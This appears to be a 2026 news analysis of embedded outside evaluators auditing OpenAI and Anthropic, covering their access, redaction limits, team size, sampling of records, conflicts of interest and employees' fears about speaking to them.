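|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many records from training and testing |
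| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Redactions; claims from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it seems closer to technical help than to an outside check.

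The limit on what Transluce can publish matters because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders won't be able to judge whether it made the right decision.

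Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

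A small team may not be able to make full use of generous access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. METR and Redwood had so much material to read at OpenAI that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

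A small team of evaluators can still find a common problem if it chooses which records to read. Suppose the team reads a random 5% of a company's records. If 60 records show the same kind of misbehaviour, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only one record shows it, the chance is 5%. Neither figure applies if the company chooses the records, because it could leave out the worst ones, deliberately or not. The right to choose the sample may therefore matter as much as the size of the team.

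Evaluators also need to be free to criticise the companies that give them access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face incident, but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A company that can withdraw access may influence what evaluators write without asking for changes.

Employees may also be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, and Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed that it was retreating from outside assessment. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more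 cautious.

Another difficulty is that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when the company they evaluate pays them. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against such commercial ties. Nonprofits can avoid this conflict if they have other funding. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR announced in August that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months.

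None of these evaluators can stop a release, but they can tell the public what a company refused to show them, which gives the company a reason to be more open. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace shows both the value of such access and the drawbacks of redactions. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access that they have yet to agree on.
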